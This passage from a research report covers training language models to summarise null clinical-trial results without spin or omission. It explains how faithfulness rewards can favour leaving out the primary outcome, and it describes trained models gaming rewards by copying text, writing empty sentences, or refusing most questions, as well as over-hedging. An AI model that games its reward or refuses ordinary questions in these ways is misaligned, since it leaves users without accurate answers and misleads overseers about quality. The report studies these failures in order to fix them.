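On medical conditions that were not in the training data, Llama 2 made 3.5 incorrect claims per answer, down from 6.8 with ordinary training on sample answers. Its correct claims rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5. In biographies, incorrect claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0 and correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so a model can become more accurate without giving less detail. Human checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama 1. However, the models answered from memory, so the experiment measured whether their claims were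 true, not whether they were faithful to a source.

Tian and colleagues also ranked answers by the model's confidence in each claim. This helped less on the medical questions, where Llama 2's accuracy reached 70% instead of 78%. Confidence would be a poor way to rank summaries of null results, because a model may assign high confidence to the claim that a drug works regardless of what the trial found.

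Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, applied the method to summaries. They scored the summaries in each pair with SummaC and with a measure of similarity in meaning, and kept the pair only if both scores favoured the same summary. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6. The newer models had less room to improve. Llama 3.2 rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small DeepSeek reasoning model rose from 82.5 to 83.2.

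The summaries also lost detail. GPT-4o mini rated the same models' summaries from before this training as better overall in seven of eight comparisons, and its explanations cited their greater detail. Ye and colleagues consider some of that detail unnecessary.

They also found that pairs of similar summaries worked better. BART scored 86.6 when the two summaries in each pair were almost identical, but only 72.0 when they were very different. A small difference may make it easier for the model to learn which words caused the error.

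### A preference pair from the example trial

Suppose the source is the results section of the example trial, including the confidence interval and the 15% threshold for an important change. A suitable pair would differ only at the end:

- **Preferred:** "In a trial of 400 patients, 20% relapsed on the new drug and 24% on the standard drug. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show which drug prevents relapses better."
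- **Rejected:** "In a trial of 400 patients, 20% relapsed on the new drug and 24% on the standard drug. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial showed that both drugs prevent relapses about equally well."

A language model calculates the probability of a text one token at a time, so the identical openings contribute equally to both fractions in the loss and cancel out. Training therefore acts only on the endings, making "too small to show" more probable after the shared opening and "showed that both drugs" less probable.

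If trained on many pairs like this one, the model could learn to write "too small to show" after every null result, regardless of the interval. The training data should also include large trials with narrow intervals, such as 0.90 to 1.07, for which the preferred and rejected endings are swapped. Some of the sources should leave out the number of patients, so that the model can't rely on trial size alone. The data should include clear benefits and harms too, or the model may describe every result as uncertain.

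Existing software might not rank this pair correctly. Each summary makes five claims, and a strict checker would accept the first four in both and reject the fifth, because the results section states neither ending. The summaries would therefore score equally, and Tian and colleagues' method would discard them because it drops tied pairs. The ranking should instead come from comparing the interval with the threshold, which takes only simple arithmetic.

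### How a reward can favour omission

In the earlier example trial, a strict checker gave the faithful summary a faithfulness score of 0.80, the "no difference" summary 0.67 and the fatigue-only summary 1.00. A model trained with this score as its reward would therefore be rewarded more for the fatigue-only summary than for the faithful one.

Many recent systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same request and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Here the average is 0.82, so the faithful summary is 0.02 below it, the "no difference" summary is 0.16 below and the fatigue-only summary is 0.18 above. Training would therefore make only the fatigue-only summary more likely, although it leaves out the failed primary outcome.

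A drift penalty limits this effect but may not prevent it. Suppose an entailment model gives the fatigue-only summary a probability of 0.98 and the faithful one 0.80. If training fully maximised Roit and colleagues' reward, it would multiply the likelihood of the fatigue-only summary relative to the faithful one by (0.98 ÷ 0.80)^((1 − α)/α), where α is the penalty's weight. This factor is about 6.2 when α = 0.1 and 2.3 when α = 0.2. A model that initially wrote the faithful summary five times as often would therefore end up writing the fatigue-only one more often when α = 0.1, but not when α = 0.2.

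Some developers deliberately exclude omissions from the score. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge already in use on AI-written clinical notes. The instructions say that information missing from a note is not an error and that the judge must not flag it. This makes sense if another test covers omissions, but the judge's score would be a poor training reward on its own. *LOOMSUM* (2026) calls this kind of failure "grounded omission" and gives an example of summaries that stay within the source but miss the claims emphasised in the reference summary.

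Training can also reward coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for true claims with a checklist of facts that an answer should include. The checklist is drawn from facts the starting model can already state correctly. For a trial summary, it could instead come from the trial's registry entry, which names the primary outcome.

Coverage could also be a condition for any reward, so that a trial summary gets none unless it reports the result for the primary outcome. *HARPO* (2026) does something similar for writing quality, which it rewards only when a checking model finds no unsupported content. Compared with adding the rewards together, this lowered the rate of unsupported content in summaries by Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, but slightly raised it in another task. An answer can still get the full writing reward if the checking model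 misses an error.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give long answers to factual questions. They used a reward with three parts:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. B is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ.

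The table shows averages over six sets of questions. "Precision" is the share of claims that are supported, and "win rate" is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
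| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers. In this table, however, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims but made the answers less relevant. In one early experiment, a model asked about an immigration lawyer wrote one sentence about him and then many correct facts about immigration law. The version the researchers chose as their main model leaves out the detail term.

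The "+ 1" in the first part may explain why answers did not get shorter. With it, an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.50, while one with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.90. The "+ 1" would also help the faithful summary of the example trial. Under a strict checker, that summary would tie with the fatigue-only one at 0.67, and under a lenient checker it would score higher, by 0.83 to 0.67. But adding five correct details about the hospitals and the patients' ages would raise the fatigue-only summary to 0.88, so a general reward for detail cannot replace checking the primary outcome.

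The experiment had no human raters. It also checked claims against the web, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would stay within a given source.

### Copying, refusing and saying little

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied long answers based on supplied passages, which is closer to summarising. The usual reward for this task is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. If s_c is the share of copied sentences with support, s_a is the share for sentences the model words itself, and ρ is the proportion of sentences it copies, the reward is

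R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

People checked a set of answers and found that 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. At those rates, a model that switched from writing its own sentences to copying would raise its reward from about 0.88 to 0.98 without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from 2026, with this reward and several common safeguards. In the table, "empty" sentences are those the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how often answers contained the expected short answer.

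| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward minus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

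All four kinds of training raised the reward but made the answers less useful. The copying penalty stopped the copying, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the questions.

Pham and colleagues' own method scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and it is not mostly copied. Training then compares the sentence with every other sentence the model sampled for that question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer.

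They tested four models on five sets of questions. Among sentences the models worded themselves, the share that were unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46%. The trained models copied less than before, did not refuse more often, and wrote answers that two judge models rated about as highly as the original models' answers. Human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. Of the training methods covered here, this one has the best evidence of improving faithfulness without making models copy or refuse more.

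The copying test could still cause trouble with null results because it counts runs of at least five words that match the source. If the source said "The difference was not statistically significant", a model that repeated the sentence would fail the test. The model would have to reword the claim to earn credit, and rewording can turn "no significant difference" into "no difference". A developer could exempt sentences that report statistical results from the test.

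The trained models also refused less often when the passages did not answer the question, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusals. An inconclusive trial similarly leaves its main question unanswered, so a developer should check whether this training makes a model more likely to give a definite answer.

### Following a source that contradicts expectations

Other recent experiments train models to rely on the text they are given, even when it conflicts with what they learned earlier. A model that summarises a null result for a widely used drug needs this ability.

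*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) trains models on invented short questions whose answers software can check by fixed rules. This training raised Llama 3 8B's overall score across 11 tasks by 22.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) bases the reward on a model's judgement of whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Adding this reward improved results on a test in which the context contradicts common knowledge, although the training questions were unrelated to that test. Average accuracy was slightly lower than with a reward for accuracy alone.

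Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less faithful to the source. *GRACE* (2026) reports that this kind of training improved the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning to the context from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithfulness at each step improved both. None of these experiments focused on null results, but the question used in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* would be easy to adapt to them.

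### Training aimed at spin

Nobody appears to have published a training run aimed at reducing spin in summaries of null results. This is based on a limited search of preprints on spin and plain-language medical summaries, so the medical literature may contain one.

Related work either detects spin or scores summaries. DeSpin, which Ajdovec and colleagues took as a starting point, uses models trained to find spin in abstracts, not to write summaries without it. *PlainQAFact* (2025) trains a classifier to separate sentences that simplify the source from sentences that add background explanations, then checks each kind against suitable evidence. Its score could be a better reward for plain-language summaries than one that penalises every explanation not found in the source. But it checks factual consistency, so a summary could pass while leaving out the primary outcome.

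A developer could train a model on the abstracts that Yun and colleagues used, which pair each spun version with a neutral one. The model would be given the spun abstract and trained to prefer a summary of the neutral version to a summary of the spun one. However, some neutral versions contain results that the spun ones leave out, so the model would also learn to state results it had not been given. The neutral colposcopy abstract also overstates its null result. The set is small, with only 30 pairs in which people wrote the neutral version, whereas Chen and colleagues used about 3,700 pairs when they tried direct preference optimisation.

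Full results sections would be better sources because they usually include the confidence interval, so the model would not have to guess. A developer could generate thousands of invented trials, label each summary by calculating whether the trial's numbers support it, and keep real trials for testing. The main uncertainty is whether a model trained on tidy invented reports would still base its summary on the interval when a real paper's discussion calls the result promising.

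## Why preference training favours confident claims, and how calibration is trained

Most chat models also go through preference training, in which developers train them to give the kinds of answers that human or automated raters prefer. Unlike a faithfulness score, this process may not involve comparing an answer with its source. If the raters prefer assertive answers, a model can learn to drop hedges even when the study it summarises was inconclusive.

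### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same request, and developers fit a reward to their choices. If answers A and B have rewards r₁ and r₂, the fitted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

In the earlier preference pair for the example trial, the careful summary ends by reporting that the trial was too small to show which drug is better, while the firm summary ends by claiming that the drugs work about equally well. If 60% of raters prefer the firm summary, its reward is higher than the careful summary's by ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.41.

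Training then raises the reward, while a penalty with weight β keeps the model close to its starting point. If training reaches the best possible balance between the two, the odds of writing the firm summary instead of the careful one grow by a factor of

(0.60 ÷ 0.40)^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is about 58. A model that at first wrote the careful summary nine times in ten would end up writing it about one time in seven. Direct preference optimisation leads to the same balance. Real training usually stops earlier, and real answers differ in many ways, but a mild preference among raters can still have a large effect on the model.

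### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone sways raters. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the style, for example asking for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked a subset for errors themselves.

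The table shows the share of answers with each kind of error, excluding refusals. An answer is "unfaithful" if it misrepresents information in the request, such as an article to be summarised.

| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Unfaithful, crowdworkers | Unfaithful, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
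| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found them about half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only 48 cautious and 57 assertive answers, so the difference they found is inconclusive (the 95% interval for the error rate in assertive answers runs from 2 percentage points lower than in cautious answers to 27 points higher). The evidence that crowdworkers missed many errors in assertive answers is much stronger.

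More assertive answers received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the tone raised the ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious received the lowest ratings, but that instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors or unfaithfulness did.

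The evidence that preference training made a model more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than Command 52B at the same rated quality. Command 52B was also trained on preference scores, but by a different method. The two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, so the training method may not be the cause. Still, Command's results suggest that a model can get good ratings without sounding very assertive.

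Under the cautious instruction, models had to write as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. A summary that accurately reports a wide confidence interval is cautious in a different way, and raters might respond to it differently.

### Readers treat plain statements as confident ones

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines how models express confidence and how people react to it. The researchers tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions using 49 different prompts. When the prompt didn't ask them to explain their reasoning or state their confidence, the models expressed certainty or doubt in at most 5% of answers.

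When the prompts asked for a level of confidence, most answers included one, but the models expressed certainty more often than they hedged. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of hedged answers and the 25% expected from guessing. The wording therefore gave some information about whether an answer was correct.

In one test, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of a model's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty, and on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is...". They looked up about 90% of answers that began with a hedge.

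This matters for summaries because deleting a hedge may be enough to make a model sound certain, even without a word like "definitely". If the same holds for medical summaries, readers would take "the new drug does not reduce relapses" as settled, although the example trial leaves the question open. However, capital cities are a simple test, and a reader of a medical summary has other reasons for doubt.

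Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training and examined the human preference datasets that developers use. They identified training on human feedback as a key cause of overconfidence and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. These findings are more direct evidence that preference training causes overconfidence than the comparison of Llama 2 with Command is, though the study looked at question answering, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

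### Tests that reward guessing

Automatic grading can have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so always guessing gives it the best expected score.

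Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should decline to answer.

The argument applies only partly to null results, because "the trial was inconclusive" describes the evidence and can be the correct answer, whereas "I don't know" describes a gap in the model's knowledge. A benchmark that labels inconclusive results properly would reward the correct answer even under ordinary grading. The problem arises when the answer key has no such label, or when it treats "no significant difference" as "no difference", as in Polzak and colleagues' benchmark.

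### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If models tend to remove hedges, papers that researchers write with their help might contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 16,754 machine-learning papers submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those of 28,192 later ones. The frequency of hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed (9.29 against 9.25).

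The abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so shorter abstracts can't explain the decline. At that length, hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. A changing mix of conferences doesn't explain the decline either, because hedges fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, both major conferences.

Jang and colleagues suggest that language models removed the hedges. They argue that a change in research norms would also have increased assertive language. But norms can change to reduce hedging without increasing assertive language, and the correlation does not show which abstracts a model had edited.

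A rough calculation also suggests that other causes contributed. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If only those abstracts had changed, even removing every hedge from them would barely account for a fall of 22.8%. The share was probably higher in machine learning and in 2025, which would make language models a more plausible explanation. Changes in topic may also have contributed, since a paper about a new system's benchmark score needs fewer hedges than one about why a method works.

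Pei and Jurgens found that hedge counts are only a rough measure of uncertainty. They can also miss spin. If a summary says only that "the new drug may reduce relapses" when reporting the example trial's primary outcome, that is still spin despite the hedge, because it mentions only the favourable possibility.

### Other explanations for overstatement

A model could overstate null results without any preference training. Language models learn by predicting text, including published abstracts. In several audits, more than half of the abstracts of trials with null primary outcomes contained spin, so a model that imitates such abstracts well will reproduce some of that spin.

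Shortening is another plausible cause. A qualification often takes more words than the claim it limits, and a model with room for one sentence may keep only the claim. Missing information can matter too. Singha Roy and colleagues reduced overstatement in research agents' reports by supplying the full documents along with instructions, without shortening the reports. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of models can't separate these causes, because the models differed in training text, preference data and much else.

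Researchers could test these explanations, which make different predictions, on an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after preference training. Both versions would summarise the same null results at several fixed lengths. If preference training is the main cause, overstatement should rise sharply between the versions at every length. If the cause is spin in the training text, the earlier version should already overstate. If the cause is shortening, both versions should get worse as the length limit tightens. No such experiment on null results appears to have been published.

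There is fairly good evidence that human raters favour assertive text and that preference training contributed to overconfidence in 2023 models. It is unknown how much of the overstatement in current summaries comes from preference training.

### Rewards for calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out true. Of all the claims to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% should be true. Developers can train for this by having the model state a probability p and giving it the reward

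1 − (p − θ)²,

where θ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. The squared part is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.3. A model that states 0.3 receives 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when the claim is true and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when it is false, which averages 0.79. More generally, if the true probability is q, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

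The model can only change the last term, and that term is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. The table compares this rule with a simpler reward, 1 minus the size of the error, which is not strictly proper.

| Stated probability | Squared error, claim true 30% of the time | Simple error, claim true 30% of the time | Squared error, claim true 90% of the time |
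|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

Under the simple rule, a model scores highest by stating 0 for a claim with a 30% chance of being true, while under the squared rule it scores highest by stating 0.3. The squared rule also penalises excessive doubt. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, a model that states 0.5 averages 0.75, while one that states 0.9 averages 0.91.

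To be useful, forecasts need *discrimination* as well as calibration, meaning they must separate likely claims from unlikely ones. If half of all claims are true, a model that assigns 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between them at all.

### Current models were underconfident about biological hypotheses

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, published in October 2026, tested both abilities on scientific evidence. Their benchmark contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology:

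- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line,
- whether a cancer cell line needs a particular gene to grow, according to experiments that disable genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing method,
- whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait in people.

For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. It then outputs the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The researchers balanced the hypotheses so that the hidden experiment supports half of them.

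They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model, in July 2026. They also trained versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. Two versions were trained with the squared-error reward; one gives its probability immediately and the other reasons first. A third was trained with a different strictly proper scoring rule and produces a number directly instead of writing it as text.

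In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual rate of support. Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
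| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, direct number | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked likely hypotheses above unlikely ones but had worse Brier scores than a forecaster that always answers 50%. Both were underconfident, meaning the hidden experiments supported the hypotheses more often than the models predicted. Training on the squared-error reward cut Qwen3's calibration error by about 90%, and all three trained versions beat the constant forecast in every area.

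"Underconfident" here means only that a model gives hypotheses too low a chance of being right. If it gives each hypothesis in a set a 10% chance and 40% of them prove right, it is also overconfident that they are wrong.

The balanced design probably explains part of the result. In the original drug and CRISPR data, only about a tenth of the measurements meet the standard for support. A model that starts from 10% and states 20% after seeing the evidence should state about 69% if the true starting rate is 50%. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.33 on the drug data and 0.31 on the CRISPR data, but only 0.08 on the genetic data, which come from a catalogue made up almost entirely of significant associations. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern less strongly. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their discrimination worse, so the starting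 rate may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers also applied a simple correction afterwards, using hypotheses with known answers to adjust each model's probabilities. This reduced their error (Brier score) to 0.200 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the original error therefore came from how the probabilities were scaled. The correction needs known answers from the same field, which a developer may not have.

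### Doubtful overall, but too easily moved

The models also overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared how much each new result changed a model's stated odds with how much the odds of support actually changed. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a lower slope means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0 without reasoning reached 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between. Random variation in the stated probabilities makes this overreaction look larger than it is for every model except the one that gives a number directly.

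Overreaction could help explain why the models in Yun and colleagues' experiment rated treatments so much higher after reading spun abstracts. A model might generally give new treatments a low chance of working but raise its estimate too far after one favourable result. The results therefore complicate the view that models simply overestimate how likely claims are to be true. If a model gives a hypothesis a low probability and still writes a confident summary, the overstatement may come from how it writes, in which case correcting its probability estimates would not remove it.

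Igoe and colleagues did not test any summaries, so this remains a possibility. Their results also may not apply to null trials. Most of the "unsupported" hypotheses had inconclusive hidden results (about 67% in the drug data and 85% in the other two areas), and the rest had results in the opposite direction. A model can do well on this test without distinguishing an inconclusive result from evidence of no important effect.

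The benefits of training also carried over only partly to new areas and tasks. When the researchers left one area out of training, the model kept 58% to 86% of its improvement in calibration on that area but almost none of its improvement in discrimination. Calibration may have carried over because every area had the same 50% rate of support. When models were asked directly which experiment to look at next, the trained model did no better than the others. It helped only when the researchers used its probabilities to calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be. Training a model to give calibrated probabilities therefore may not make its summaries calibrated.

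### From probabilities to prose

Summaries seldom state probabilities, so training has to connect wording with what readers will believe. To make this connection, Band and colleagues, in the 2024 paper *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, first taught Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in its answers, such as an estimated chance that a claim is true. A language model simulating a reader then used each answer to forecast the answers to related questions, and the reward was higher when the forecasts were better calibrated. The trained model's answers led to better-calibrated forecasts than those of models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. The improvement extended to scientific and biomedical questions.

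The model wrote from memory, so the experiment didn't test faithfulness to a source. But a similar reward could suit null results. A developer could simulate trials with known true effects, have a model summarise each one, and ask the reader for the probability of an important benefit, an important harm or neither. For the example trial, someone with no other information about the drug would give an important benefit about 54%, an important harm about 4%, and neither about 41%. (This calculation treats all effects as equally likely beforehand. Real new drugs seldom bring large benefits, so the first figure is probably too high.)

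A reader given the fatigue-only summary would know nothing about relapses and would forecast poorly. This reward would therefore discourage omission, which the faithfulness scores discussed earlier can encourage. It would also discourage claims of equivalence and summaries too vague to inform the reader. It would fail if spin misled the simulated reader in a way the score didn't catch, so the developer would need to compare the simulated reader's forecasts with people's.

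Later methods mostly train stated confidence in single answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. In its experiments, the usual reward alone made calibration worse, while the combination improved it without reducing accuracy. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and corrected for this during preference training. Igoe and colleagues note that researchers have applied such methods mainly to factual questions and mathematics.

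### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be calibrated and not convey more or less confidence than it has. It should also not create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. The fatigue-only summary would break this rule even though each of its claims is true.

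The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. They rank responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. They also say that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying. OpenAI revises the Model Spec, so a developer who relies on a particular rule should check the latest version.

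OpenAI's ranking makes sense for questions with a known answer, but it could mislead a grader of null results. "The trial was inconclusive" is a confident, correct answer about what the trial showed, but a grader might mistake it for a hedged answer and rank it too low.

The companies have published less about how well training instils these standards. Anthropic has described using its constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. OpenAI has described deliberative alignment, a method in which models learn the text of the company's safety rules and reason about them before answering. Neither company appears to have published a test of whether such training reduces spin in summaries of null results.

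### A favourable press release for the example trial

Suppose a user gives a model the full results of the example trial and asks for a press release that makes the new drug look as good as possible. The user already knows the results, so the people the release could mislead are journalists and patients. Spin may easily sway them, as it did patients and caregivers in Boutron and colleagues' experiments with health news.

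No single rule in the standards settles the case. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, and the constitution does not count persuasive writing that a user requests as lying. Whether Claude should help someone mislead others is a question about harm. OpenAI's rules on uncertainty and omission mainly protect the user. But both companies ask their models to consider harm to other people, and a press release that overstates a drug's benefits or safety could affect treatment decisions.

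The model can help without refusing. It can make the release lively, explain why the disease matters and point out that the trial was randomised. It should replace wording that the results do not support:

| Favourable wording | Problem | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|
| "New drug cuts relapses by 17%" | The interval runs from 42% fewer relapses to 21% more | "20% relapsed on the new drug and 24% on the standard drug, a difference that was not statistically significant" |
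| "Works as well as standard treatment" | The interval extends past both limits for an important difference | "The trial was too small to show which drug prevents relapses better" |
| "Safe and well tolerated" | There were only 6 serious adverse events against 3 | "There were too few serious adverse events to compare safety" |
| "Patients have more energy" | Fatigue was one of eight secondary outcomes | "Patients reported less fatigue, a secondary finding that needs confirmation" |

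The headline needs the most care, because many people will read nothing else. "Trial leaves relapse question open, with early sign of less fatigue" is about as favourable as the evidence allows. Moving fatigue to the front would put the secondary outcome first, a pattern that DeSpin flags as possible spin. The model should also tell the user what it changed and why. If the user insists on the 17% headline without the interval, the model should decline to write it and offer to finish the rest.

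### When hedging goes too far

A model trained only to avoid overstatement could start to hedge everything, which would also mislead readers. If a large trial's confidence interval excludes every important difference between two drugs, writing "more research is needed to determine whether the drugs differ" would hide a useful result. Writing the same sentence after a trial that clearly showed harm could lead a doctor to keep prescribing the harmful drug.

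Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of unnecessary hedging in a game of 50 questions. Players earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked it up instead. When the model hedged five correct answers among the first 20, players scored lower in those rounds than they did with a well-calibrated model. Five confident wrong answers also lowered scores, and this effect lasted into the later rounds, when the model's wording was accurate again. Overconfidence may therefore do more lasting damage, though the comparison is imprecise because the study recruited only 25 people for each version.

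Hedging everything also makes hedges less informative. If a model writes "may" after both small and large trials, readers can't tell which results are uncertain. A better summary hedges only the uncertain claims. In the example trial, the relapse rates among the 400 patients are known exactly and need no hedge, but the claim about which drug works better needs one. The paired reports described earlier, which differ only in their confidence intervals, would be a better test of this than a count of hedges.
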